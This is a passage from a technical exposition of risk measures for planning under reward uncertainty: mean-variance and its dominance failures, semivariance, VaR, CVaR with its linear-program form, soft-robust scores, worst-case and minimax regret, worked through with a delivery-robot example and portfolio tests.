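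The other standard case is normally distributed returns. The mean and variance then determine the whole distribution, and anyone with an increasing concave utility function prefers a higher mean and a lower variance. Mean minus λ times variance also equals the entropic criterion with β = 1/(2λ). Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that under normality the portfolio with the least variance also has the best tail average, for any tail fraction up to one half, as long as the required mean is a binding constraint. A Gaussian posterior over feature weights makes a policy's expected return normally distributed, because that return is a linear combination of those weights. The normality condition fails for the delivery robot, whose posterior has one bad reward function in ten.

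Markowitz never thought the method needed either condition. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls that belief a common mistake, which confuses sufficient conditions with necessary ones. He accepts expected utility as the standard and asks only that some portfolio on the frontier come close to maximising it, for a wide variety of concave utility functions. His 1959 book had already made this case, in its last chapters, because he feared that no money manager would read a book that opened with axioms. The argument uses a Taylor approximation around the mean:

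E[U] ≈ U(μ) + ½ · U″(μ) · σ²

The approximation is good when the returns are not too spread out. In 1979 Markowitz and Haim Levy tested it on the annual returns of 149 investment companies. They calculated the average utility and the mean-variance approximation for each company, and correlated the two across companies. Markowitz reports a correlation of 0.997 for logarithmic utility and 0.999 for the square root. For logarithmic utility, the correlation was only 0.880 on 97 individual stocks, whose returns vary more, but it was 0.998 on portfolios of only five or six stocks.

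A high correlation between scores does not guarantee that the top-ranked portfolio is a good choice, so it matters that later work also compared the chosen portfolios. In *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*, which also uses historical returns, the two methods often led to nearly identical portfolios. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, derives Markowitz's mix of risky assets from any smooth concave utility function by expanding around the wealth the investor would have with no risky assets. Adding the next term of the expansion, which accounts for skewed returns, changes the split between stocks and bonds by less than 2 percentage points on a century of monthly US data.

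The approximation did worst for investors with extreme risk aversion. For the utility −exp(−10(1 + R)), where R is the return, Levy and Markowitz found a correlation of only 0.447. They dismissed this case as pathological because such an investor would prefer a certain 10% return to a gamble with equal chances of a 0% return and an arbitrarily large one.

The dismissal is reasonable for investors, but a robot with much milder preferences can have the same problem if its returns are spread out enough. With the utility 1 − e^(−0.1x), under which the robot chose route C in the previous section, the approximation gives 0.37 for C, and the true expected utility is 0.36. For B, it gives 0.20, and the true figure is −0.14. The approximation still ranks the three routes correctly, but it badly understates the harm of a rare return of −20. The good results in finance come from diversified portfolios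 and short holding periods, which are very different from a reward posterior with one disastrous candidate.

Markowitz asks people who prefer other measures of risk either to say why they reject expected utility or to show that their measure approximates it better than variance does. The challenge is fair, and he says that they never offer such a test.

### A better route with a lower score

A variance penalty lowers a plan's score for unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. Suppose the robot also has a route D that returns 4 under the first nine reward functions and 40 under the tenth, perhaps because it passes a job that only the tenth rewards. D is never worse than A, which returns 4 under all ten. But D has a mean of 7.6 and a variance of 116.64, so at λ = 0.1 it scores −4.06, while A scores 4. A route that returned 11.2 under nine reward functions and −24.8 under the tenth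 would have the same mean and variance as D, and so the same score.

The low score can change which route the robot takes. If all four routes are available, it takes D for λ below about 0.024, then C until λ passes 0.11, and A after that. A very cautious robot therefore gives up a chance of 36 extra points, even though taking that chance carried no risk of losing any.

Karl Borch made this objection in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. The first pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, and the second pays 45 or −5 with equal chances. Their means are 10 and 20 and their variances are 225 and 625, so an investor with λ = 0.025 is indifferent between them, and a more cautious investor picks the first, which is plainly worse. Borch showed how to build such a pair of gambles, differing only in the prize, from any two different combinations of mean and standard deviation.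 He concluded that indifference curves over mean and standard deviation cannot exist, and told his students not to take mean-variance analysis seriously in practice.

That conclusion was too strong. David Baron replied in 1977 that an investor who cares only about mean and variance has quadratic utility, and that at least one of Borch's prizes must lie beyond the peak of that utility curve. For the two tickets, the peak is at 35, halfway between 25 and 45, which is why the two prizes have equal utility. If no payoff can exceed 35, the example cannot arise. Johnstone and Lindley add that this limit must apply to every possible payoff, not just the mean.

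Baron's reply saves the theory but creates a considerable difficulty for planning. At λ = 0.1, increasing a route's return under one reward function lowers the route's score if that return is already more than 5 points above the route's mean. Routes A, B and C stay within this limit, but D's return under the tenth reward function is 32.4 points above its mean. A planner that searches over millions of policies has no simple way to check in advance that none of them exceeds the limit.

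D can still be useful to a mean-variance planner when combined with B, because it does well exactly when B does badly. A robot that took B on nine of every sixteen trips and D on the other seven would average 6.25 per trip whichever reward function was right. This mixture has no variance and beats A under all ten reward functions. The robot will never find the mixture if it scores each route separately and discards the low scorers.

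### Counting only the bad surprises

The obvious fix is to penalise only returns that fall below some reference level. Markowitz devoted a chapter of his 1959 book, also called *Portfolio Selection*, to the semivariance, the average squared shortfall below that level, with returns above it counting as zero shortfall. If the reference level is the mean, D has a semivariance of 11.66 and scores 6.43 at λ = 0.1, ahead of C at 4.19 and A at 4.

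This does not fully restore dominance. A bigger prize raises the mean, and the nine ordinary returns of 4 then fall further below it. If D returned more than about 115 under the tenth reward function, it would again score less than A. There are two ways round this:

- The planner can measure shortfalls from a fixed target instead. The criterion then becomes the expected value of x − λ · max(t − x, 0)², where t is the target. This is an ordinary expected utility and always gives credit for a better return. With a target of 4, D scores 7.6.
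- The planner can keep the mean as the reference level but subtract the square root of the semivariance, with a weight of at most 1. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* proves that this criterion respects stochastic dominance, a ranking that also covers cases like A and D. With a weight of 1, D scores 4.18 and stays ahead of A however large the prize.

Both versions are less convenient to compute than variance. The variance of any mixture can be calculated from a table of covariances, but a semivariance has to be recomputed from the individual scenarios for each mixture.

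*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) stays closer to Markowitz. Its criterion gives the same score as mean minus λ times variance wherever more reward raises that score. Elsewhere, it caps the highest returns at the point where more reward would start to lower the score. At λ = 0.1, D's return of 40 is capped at 9.56, and D's score becomes 4.28. The robot then chooses D over C, which scores 4.1, and A, which scores 4.

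They also write the criterion as a contest with an imaginary opponent, who may change the probabilities but pays for doing so:

score = min over q of { Σ q_i · x_i + (1/4λ) · (Σ q_i²/p_i − 1) }

Here p_i are the original probabilities, q_i the altered ones and x_i the returns. For route C at λ = 0.1, the opponent raises the probability of the tenth reward function from 0.10 to 0.28. This lowers the mean from 5 to 3.2, and the penalty for altering the probabilities adds 0.9, giving 4.1, exactly the mean-variance score. For route D, the opponent does best by lowering the probability of the tenth reward function as far as possible, which is to zero. The ordinary variance penalty behaves as if the probability could become negative, which is why dominance fails.

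In one of their examples, an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one whose best payoff is 1.05, with probability 0.1. Under the ordinary criterion, the investor should borrow to hold 2.08 times their wealth in the risky asset. When the best payoff rises to 1.10, the optimal holding falls to 1.36, and at a payoff of 3 it is 0.06. Under the monotone criterion, the holding falls to 1.84 and stays there however high the best payoff rises.

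With the cut-off, the criterion no longer penalises high returns, but increases in return beyond a certain point do not affect the score. D would score 4.28 whether it returned 40 or 4,000 under the tenth reward function, so the robot would treat the two as equally good.

### Errors in the means and covariances

All these calculations assume that the planner knows the means and covariances. In practice someone has to estimate them, and 100 securities require estimates of 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. Markowitz left this problem largely open in 1952. He suggested starting from past data and letting experienced people adjust the figures, and expected that better methods could be found.

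Small errors matter most when two options are nearly interchangeable. Suppose two funds both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.95. At λ = 0.01, the best portfolio is an even split. If the investor overestimates one mean by 0.4 percentage points, the optimiser puts all the money into that fund. If the funds were uncorrelated, the same error would raise that fund's share only from 50% to 52.5%. After 25 years of annual data, the estimated difference between the correlated funds' means still has a standard error of about 1.3 points, roughly three times the error that moves all the money into one fund. Errors in the covariance can make the portfolio even more sensitive. If the investor also estimates the correlation as 0.99 instead of 0.95, overestimating one mean by 0.08 points has the same effect.

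An optimiser searches for high means and low covariances, so it tends to pick securities whose means are overestimated or whose covariances are underestimated. Palomar's *Portfolio Optimization* (2024) says that most practitioners add heuristics to the plain Markowitz portfolio or avoid it. One common remedy is shrinkage, which makes extreme values less extreme by pulling the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern.

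A Bayesian planner can also include uncertainty about the means in its measure of risk. Markowitz splits the total variance into the average variance within each hypothesis and the variance of the mean across hypotheses. If the hypotheses are reward functions, the first part is outcome randomness and the second is reward uncertainty. For the two correlated funds, though, uncertainty about the means after 25 years raises the variance of the difference between their returns by only 4%, so the optimiser reacts to an error almost as strongly as before.

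The delivery robot's most important estimate is q, the probability of the tenth reward function, because it affects both the mean and the variance. At λ = 0.1, the robot takes B if q is below about 0.024, C if q is between that and about 0.106, and A if q is higher, so the assumed value of 0.10 is just below the point where it switches from C to A. If the robot instead plans from a sample of twenty reward functions drawn from its posterior, there is a 12% chance that the sample omits the tenth. Every route then appears to have zero variance, and the robot takes B however large λ is.

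## Penalising the worst outcomes: conditional value-at-risk

A variance penalty counts an unexpected gain as a risk. Value-at-risk (VaR), which banks have long used and regulators wrote into their rules, depends only on the bad end of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, argue that VaR is a poor basis for decisions and that conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, should replace it.

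### Value-at-risk

The VaR of a return X at tail fraction α is a quantile:

VaR_α(X) = the largest x for which P(X < x) ≤ α

In finance, VaR is usually expressed as a loss, which reverses the sign. Here it is a return, so a higher VaR is better. At α = 0.05, routes A, B and C have VaRs of 4, −20 and −4, so the delivery robot takes A. At α = 0.2, the VaRs are 4, 8 and 6, so it takes B.

The choice of B at α = 0.2 shows the most serious fault of VaR. B returns −20 under the tenth reward function, but that function has only a tenth of the posterior probability, so VaR at 0.2 does not depend on how low the return is. If B returned −20,000 there, its VaR would still be 8. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that VaR gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, which is an odd measure to use when the concern is how large the loss might be.

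VaR can also jump as α changes. B's VaR rises from −20 to 8 as α passes 0.1, so a designer undecided between 9% and 11% gets opposite advice. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider this instability alarming in a measure that banks use to manage enormous sums. Such jumps always occur when the distribution consists of a finite number of scenarios, as a sampled reward posterior does.

A third fault is that VaR can discourage diversification. Suppose the robot also has a route E, which crosses a different patch of unfamiliar ground and returns −20 under the ninth reward function and 8 under the other nine. At α = 0.15, B and E both have a VaR of 8, because each returns −20 with a probability of only 0.1. If the robot splits its trips evenly between them, it averages −6 per trip under the ninth and tenth reward functions and 8 under the rest. The worst average improves from −20 to −6, but the bad results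 now cover 20% of the posterior, which is more than 15%, so the VaR falls from 8 to −6. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) show how to construct such cases in general from two losses whose probabilities are each below α but add up to more than α.

The same example shows why VaR is hard to optimise. If the robot takes B on a share w of its trips and E on the rest, the VaR is 8 − 28 · min(w, 1 − w). This is highest, at 8, when w = 0 or w = 1, and lowest, at −6, when w = 1/2. A planner that improves its policy in small steps will move towards whichever maximum is nearer, and with many routes there can be many local maxima with different values. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier studies that found several local optima of this kind in financial portfolios.

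VaR does not have these faults when returns are normally distributed and α is below one half. It is then the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so portfolios with equal means rank in the same order by VaR as by variance.

### Averaging the tail

CVaR, also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk, is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. If the return has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of all returns at or below the VaR.

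That simpler definition fails when the number of reward functions is finite. At α = 0.2, route B has a VaR of 8, which is also its highest return. The mean of its returns at or below 8 is therefore taken over the whole posterior and equals 5.2. The mean of its returns strictly below 8 is −20, but this covers only a tenth of the posterior. Neither mean covers exactly the worst fifth.

Rockafellar and Uryasev solve this by splitting the probability that sits at the VaR. The worst fifth of B's outcomes consists of the 0.1 probability of −20 and another 0.1 taken from the 0.9 probability of 8:

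(0.1 × (−20) + 0.1 × 8) / 0.2 = −6

In general, one sorts the returns from worst to best and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches α, counting only as much of the last return as is needed. If x_k is that last return, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) · [ Σ_{i<k} p_i · x_i + (α − Σ_{i<k} p_i) · x_k ]

The splitting matters because, as *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* warns, the plain mean of the returns beyond the VaR can fail as a risk measure when the distribution has jumps. For routes B and E at α = 0.15, the mean of the returns at or below the VaR is 5.2 for each route alone and −6 for an even split, so this average discourages diversification, as VaR does. The correct CVaR is −10.7 for each route alone and −6 for the split. As the robot's share of trips on B changes, the CVaR has a single peak, at one half.

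CVaR changes continuously with α, even when VaR jumps. For α ≥ 0.1, CVaR is 8 − 2.8/α for route B and 6 − 1/α for route C. Route A's CVaR is 4 for every α.

| α | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | B |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | B or C |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | C |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | A or C |
| 0.2 | 4 | −6.0 | 1.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 4 | −20.0 | −4.0 | A |

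The robot's choice therefore changes at α = 0.9 and again at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 or less, the tail contains only the worst reward function, so CVaR is the same as the worst case. This happens whenever α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome. A planner with 50 equally likely samples and α = 0.01 therefore considers only the worst sample.

In finance, the tail fraction α is usually set to 1%, 5% or 10%. With only ten reward functions, all three values lead to route A. The more interesting choices occur at larger values of α, which few banks would consider cautious.

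### From an average to a linear program

Computing CVaR from its definition requires the VaR first, and the VaR changes with every change of policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution was a formula that avoids this. For returns, it reads

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − E[(z − X)₊] / α }

where (z − X)₊ is the shortfall of the return below z, and is zero if the return is above z.

To see why the formula works, suppose the robot can trade its uncertain return for z points now. If the return turns out to be less than z, the robot loses 1/α points for each point of shortfall. If the return is more than z, the robot keeps only the z points. The formula gives the expected value of the best such trade.

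Raising z by one point adds one point to the objective, but it also adds a penalty of 1/α whenever the return is below z, which averages P(X < z)/α. Raising z therefore improves the objective until the probability of a return below z reaches α, and lowers it after that. The best z is the α-quantile, which is the VaR.

At that value of z, all the shortfall comes from the worst α share of outcomes, so the total shortfall is α · z minus the probability-weighted sum of those outcomes. Dividing this by α and subtracting the result from z gives the average of the worst α share, which is the CVaR. Outcomes exactly equal to z have no shortfall, so it makes no difference how much of their probability belongs to the tail. The formula therefore also holds for discrete distributions, as the 2002 paper proved.

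For route B at α = 0.2, the expression takes these values:

| z | Expected shortfall below z | z minus five times the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 0 | 2.0 | −10 |
| 8 | 2.8 | −6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | −14 |

The maximum is −6, as before, and occurs at z = 8, the VaR. At α = 0.1, every z from −20 to 8 gives the maximum value of −20, so the maximum determines the CVaR but not a single VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev attribute the stability of CVaR to this difference, because the maximum value generally changes more smoothly than the z that attains it.

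The formula is most useful when the planner is also choosing a policy. It can maximise over the policy and z together, because the order of two maximisations does not matter. The expression is concave in z and the returns, so if each return is linear in the planner's decision variables, a local maximum is also a global one. With n equally likely samples, where x_k is the return under sample k, the problem is

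maximise z − (1/(αn)) · Σ_k u_k

subject to u_k ≥ z − x_k and u_k ≥ 0 for every k

The variable u_k is the shortfall in sample k. Larger values of u_k lower the objective, so at the optimum each u_k equals the greater of z − x_k and 0. If the samples have unequal probabilities, p_k replaces 1/n. Portfolio returns are linear in the shares invested, and a policy's expected return under each reward function is linear in its occupancy measure, so in both cases the problem is a linear program with one extra variable per sample, plus z.

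A designer can also constrain CVaR instead of maximising it, with different limits for different tail fractions. The robot might maximise its mean return subject to an average of at least 0 over the worst fifth of cases and at least −5 over the worst tenth. Route B fails both conditions, with −6 and −20. Route C satisfies both, with 1 and −4, and has a higher mean than A, so the robot takes C. Each limit requires its own z, but the constraints remain linear.

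### The coherence axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four axioms that a good measure of risk should satisfy. Such a measure assigns each return X a number ρ(X) that expresses how risky it is. One can think of ρ(X) as the smallest sure payment that would make X acceptable.

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
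- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount c to the return lowers the risk by c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the return by a factor k ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kX) = k · ρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

All four hold when ρ is minus the CVaR. VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. Mean minus λ times variance violates monotonicity, which is why a robot that uses it could prefer route A to route D even though D is never worse, whereas CVaR never ranks D below A.

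Acerbi and Tasche give a one-line proof of subadditivity for a sample. The X parts of the lowest w values of X + Y add up to at least the sum of the lowest w values of X, and the same is true of Y. The worst cases of a combination are therefore no worse than the two separate sets of worst cases together. A bank needs this property if it sets aside capital for each branch separately and wants the total to cover the whole bank.

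They refuse to call VaR a risk measure at all, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. That is too strong, because positive homogeneity is open to doubt. Föllmer and Weber point out that, under a coherent measure, an acceptable position remains acceptable when it becomes a million times larger, which few regulators would allow. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which reward diversification but do not have to scale in this way.

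Because CVaR is homogeneous, the delivery robot's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 for α stay the same if the designer doubles every reward, whereas the thresholds for λ change. Homogeneity is a drawback when the robot repeats its route. A thousand trips make every return a thousand times larger, which doesn't change the robot's choice. With α = 0.6, it chooses C for a single trip, risking a return of −4, and also for a thousand trips, risking −4,000. A mean-variance planner with λ = 0.1 would choose C for one trip and A for a thousand. Designers who could bear the small loss but not the large one would have to lower α themselves.

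A risk measure can also be coherent without satisfying the axioms of expected utility. CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms but violates the independence axiom.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong posterior

Another way to write CVaR is as the lowest mean that results from altering the probabilities within a limit:

CVaR_α = min over q of { Σ q_i · x_i }, where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/α and Σ q_i = 1

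Here p_i are the original probabilities and q_i the altered ones. This is called the dual form. To find the minimum, we put as much probability as allowed on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. At α = 0.2, each probability can grow at most fivefold. The probability of the tenth reward function can therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and B's mean return becomes 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 8 = −6.

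Here, the imaginary opponent can change the probabilities without penalty, but only up to the limit, whereas the monotone mean-variance criterion penalises every change.

The dual form shows that a policy's true mean return is at least its CVaR if no reward function is more than 1/α times as probable as the posterior implies. At α = 0.6, route C has a CVaR of 4.33, so its mean is at least 4.33 as long as the tenth reward function has a probability of no more than one in six. This also suggests a way to choose α without deciding how risk-averse to be. A designer who thinks the posterior's probabilities could be too low by a factor of two would set α to 0.5.

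The designer could get the same effect on B and C by raising the probability of the tenth reward function to one in six by hand. But with CVaR, the designer does not have to know in advance which probability is too low. If the robot is choosing between B and E, the tenth function is the dangerous one for B and the ninth for E, and the minimum accounts for both.

The guarantee has two limits. First, whether it covers an error in a probability depends on the ratio between the correct and estimated values, not the difference. If the posterior gives a disastrous reward function a probability of 0.001 and the correct figure is 0.05, α must be 0.02 or less to cover the error. Second, no α, however small, covers a reward function to which the posterior gives zero probability.

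Föllmer and Weber describe how, under mild conditions, every coherent risk measure is the worst mean over some set of probability distributions. The earlier rule that allowed the tenth reward function any probability from 0.05 to 0.15 is also a coherent risk measure, but its set differs from CVaR's. Among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, CVaR is the least cautious one that is never more optimistic than VaR at the same α.

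### Two tests on portfolios

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their formula on two financial problems. The first involved a portfolio of three assets: the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks. They assumed normally distributed monthly returns and required the portfolio's mean return to be at least 1.1% a month.

With normal returns, CVaR at α = 0.05 is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for VaR. The example uses normal returns because the portfolio with the least variance then also has the best CVaR, and quadratic programming can find it exactly. That portfolio has 45% in the S&P 500, 12% in bonds and 43% in small companies. Its VaR is a loss of 9.0%, and in the worst 5% of months it loses 11.6% on average.

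With 20,000 random samples, the linear program's estimates of that average loss were within about 1% at all three tail fractions, and no run took longer than a minute and a half on a 300 MHz computer. The portfolios were less accurate. At α = 0.01 with 5,000 samples, the program put 64% in the S&P 500 and 4% in bonds, although its estimate of CVaR was off by only about 1%. Quite different portfolios have almost the same CVaR here, so minimising CVaR gives little reason to prefer one over another. Samples spread more evenly than random ones gave better results, with errors below 1% with 10,000 or more samples.

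This test shows that the method computes what it should, but it cannot show that CVaR leads to better decisions than variance, because the two criteria agree when returns are normal.

The second test is more informative about the choice of criterion. It used a portfolio of Mitsubishi and Komatsu shares and options on them. The options make the distribution of returns far from normal. Rockafellar and Uryasev examined one-day losses in 1,000 simulated scenarios, with α = 0.05. The initial portfolio had a VaR of −658,000 yen and a CVaR of −2,022,000 yen. They then changed one position at a time to improve the CVaR.

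| Position changed | VaR (yen) | CVaR (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsubishi call option, six months | 205,927 | −1,183,040 |
| Komatsu call option, strike price 900 | 1,200,000 | −593,078 |
| Komatsu call option, strike price 760 | 1,200,000 | −363,556 |
| Four Komatsu options together | 1,400,000 | −37,335 |

After the first of these changes, the portfolio gains at least 205,927 yen in 95% of scenarios and loses 1,183,040 yen on average in the other 5%. Someone who looked only at VaR might conclude that it carried no risk of loss. The second and third rows have the same VaR, but the average tail loss is 63% larger in the second.

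Changing a single position to optimise CVaR gave almost the same hedges that Helmut Mausser and Dan Rosen had found earlier by optimising VaR. The practical gain came from adjusting four positions at once, which reduced the average tail loss to about a tenth of the best single-position result. The four-position optimisation used a method that works directly on the kinks in the objective, so the size of the problem did not grow with the number of scenarios.

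All these figures come from the same 1,000 scenarios that the optimiser used, and only 50 of those make up the worst 5%. The test therefore shows how much VaR can leave out, but not how the hedges would have performed on new data. The 2002 paper did include later data in an experiment on tracking a stock index. Limits on CVaR reduced risk both on the data used for fitting and on the later data.

### Why a small tail needs many samples

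A planner that estimates CVaR from n samples averages only about αn of them. To have 100 samples in the tail, it needs 500 in total at α = 0.2 and 10,000 at α = 0.01.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, make this precise for learning algorithms whose losses lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the true CVaR of the loss exceeds its estimate by at most an amount of the order of

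√( estimated CVaR · K / (αn) )

where K grows with the required confidence and with how far the algorithm has moved from its initial guess. The number of samples appears only in the product αn, so halving α doubles the number of samples needed for the same bound, if the estimated tail loss stays the same. The bound is also tighter when that loss is small.

For example, if the delivery robot draws 100 reward functions from its posterior, it will typically draw the tenth function between 7 and 13 times. The standard error is then 0.84 points for B's mean return and 4.2 points for its CVaR at α = 0.2.

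The estimates also tend to be too optimistic. The formula uses the z that gives the best result on the sample, and the planner then picks the policy with the best estimate, so both steps favour results that look good because of chance in the tail. In the three-asset test, where the true answer was known, the estimated tail loss was too small in all fifteen runs with evenly spread samples and in nine of the fifteen with random ones. The largest error, 8%, occurred with α = 0.01 and 1,000 samples, where only ten samples were in the tail.

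CVaR is harder to estimate when returns have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) shows that an estimate of VaR converges at the usual rate without any restriction on the tail, since a quantile does not depend on the size of the returns beyond it. Comparable guarantees for CVaR require the tail to be light.

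The same property makes CVaR vulnerable to bad data. Suppose one of the worst five reward functions in a sample of 100 has a mistake in its scale, and the return under it is 10,000 points too low. This lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 by 2,000 points and the mean by 100, but the VaR hardly changes. Statisticians would therefore call VaR more robust. Föllmer and Weber reply that CVaR is meant to be sensitive to the tail, and describe a finer definition of robustness under which CVaR gets the highest possible score. Their reply is fair where extreme losses are real. But in a reward posterior, an extreme return may be real or come from a badly scaled reward function, and the CVaR is the same in either case.

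Drawing more samples from a reward posterior often takes little compute, but it reduces only the sampling error, not errors in the posterior itself.

### Adding the mean back

CVaR depends only on the returns in the tail. Route D returns 36 more points than route A under the tenth reward function and the same under the others, but both routes have a CVaR of 4 for every α up to 0.9, so a planner maximising CVaR could pick either.

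Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two measures:

score = (1 − κ) · mean + κ · CVaR_α

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. They use it for uncertainty about how the world responds to actions, but it applies equally to a reward posterior. They proposed it as a replacement for maximising a quantile of the return, which was the most common robust objective in their field. A quantile ignores both the average and the severity of the worst cases, and is hard to optimise because it is not concave. The combined score accounts for both and is concave in the returns.

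With α = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, D scores 5.8 and A scores 4, so they no longer tie. With only the original three routes, the robot takes B when κ is below about 0.03, C from there up to 0.25, and A above that. CVaR at α = 0.2 alone always selects A, whereas the combination lets a designer account for the worst fifth of cases without sacrificing every gain in the others.

The dual form explains the difference. Under CVaR alone, the altered probability of a reward function can fall to zero, and its returns then have no influence on the score. Lobo and colleagues prove that in the combined score, it must stay between two limits:

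(1 − κ) · p_i ≤ q_i ≤ (1 − κ + κ/α) · p_i

With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the probability of each reward function can fall to half its original value or rise to triple it. The probability of 0.1 can therefore range from 0.05 to 0.3. Route D's mean is lowest when this probability is 0.05, so the return of 40 still contributes to it. Route B has its lowest mean, −0.4, when the probability is 0.3.

Adding the lower limit also reduces the upper limit. CVaR at α = 0.2 protects against a probability that is too low by a factor of five, but the combination with κ = 0.5 protects only against a factor of three. To restore the factor of five with the same κ, a designer has to reduce α to one ninth, and a smaller tail needs more samples.

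## Worst-case, regret and exponential criteria

At a tail fraction of one tenth or less, CVaR depends only on the delivery robot's worst reward function, not on that function's exact probability. Worst-case planning and minimax regret use no probabilities at all, only a list of the reward functions that might be right. The entropic criterion uses the whole posterior but gives exponentially more weight to low returns.

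### Guarding against the worst case

The worst-case criterion, also called maximin, picks the policy whose lowest expected return is highest:

max over π of { min over r in R of V(π, r) }

Here R is the set of plausible reward functions and V(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under r. The lowest returns of routes A, B and C are 4, −20 and −4, so the robot takes A.

The main attraction of the worst-case criterion is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the probabilities assigned to the reward functions. As long as the right reward function is in R, route A returns at least 4 points. A planner that may randomise can sometimes guarantee a higher expected return. The earlier mixture of routes B and D, for example, has an expected return of 6.25 under every reward function, whereas A or D alone guarantees only 4.

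The guarantee depends entirely on which reward functions are in R. If the designer leaves out the tenth function, the robot takes B. The designer might also add a function that accounts for the forgotten playground, under which A returns −30 while B and C still return 8 and 6. A robot that must commit to one route then takes C, however improbable the new function is.

A Gaussian posterior usually has no worst case, because it gives every reward function some probability density. A planner that instead uses the lowest return in a sample becomes more cautious as it draws more samples, even though the extra samples add no information about what people want. If returns are normally distributed, the lowest of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a thousand is about 3.2 below.

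The "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" model makes R less extreme by limiting the number of states whose rewards can differ from their expected values. If a route crosses five patches of ground and the reward for each could be 3 points lower than expected, the worst-case total is 15 points below the expected total without a limit, but only 3 points below it if one patch can deviate. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best randomised policy efficiently in this model when only the rewards are uncertain. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found that the best deterministic policy is NP-hard to compute, even if only one final reward can deviate. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

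*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* adds some probability information to the worst-case criterion. The designer specifies nested sets of reward functions, each with a confidence level, and the planner maximises its expected return under the least favourable distribution consistent with them. If the designer is 85% confident that the right function is among the first nine, that distribution gives the tenth a probability of 0.15. The robot then takes C, as it did when the tenth function's probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15.

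Even with a well-chosen set, the worst-case criterion compares returns under different reward functions. Suppose every return under the tenth function were 30 points higher, so that A, B and C returned 34, 10 and 26 there. The order of the routes under that function and the gaps between them would stay the same. But the lowest returns of A, B and C across the set would be 4, 8 and 6, so the robot would switch to B.

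### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, consider worst-case planning too conservative and use regret instead. The regret of a policy under a reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that same function. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of { max over r in R of [ V*(r) − V(π, r) ] }

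V*(r) is the highest expected return that any policy can reach under r. For the robot, it is 8 under the first nine reward functions and 4 under the tenth.

| Choice | Regret under the first nine | Regret under the tenth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Route B | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Route C | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| A with probability 0.6, C with 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the robot must take a single route, it takes A. If it takes A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected regret is 2 + 2p under the first nine functions and 8 − 8p under the tenth. Both equal 3.2 at p = 0.6, and no other mixture of the three routes has a lower worst-case expected regret. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains why randomising can also help in choosing medical or social treatments. When the data cannot settle whether a treatment helps or harms, randomising balances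 the regret from the two possible mistakes. If the sign of the treatment effect is known, the best policy doesn't randomise.

On any one trip, the robot still takes either A or C after the coin flip, so its regret under the tenth function is 0 or 8. Randomizing does hedge over many trips, because a robot that takes A on three trips in five and C on the other two has an average regret of 3.2 points per trip whichever reward function is right.

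Adding a constant to every return under one reward function does not change any regret, because it changes V*(r) and V(π, r) by the same amount. With 30 extra points under the tenth function, the best return there is 34 and the regrets are still 0, 24 and 8. Regret doesn't depend on a reward function's zero point, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves arbitrary. It does depend on the unit, so if all returns under the tenth function were doubled, the robot should take A with probability 0.78 instead of 0.6.

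Regan and Boutilier also value regret because it helps decide what to ask people. Route A's largest regret is 4, so no answer from the designer could lead to a route that beats it by more than 4 points. Its worst-case return does not show how much there is to gain. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses this idea to find a good policy with as little detail about the reward function as possible. Regan and Boutilier report that questions chosen this way reduced regret quickly and led to provably optimal policies while much about the reward was still unknown.

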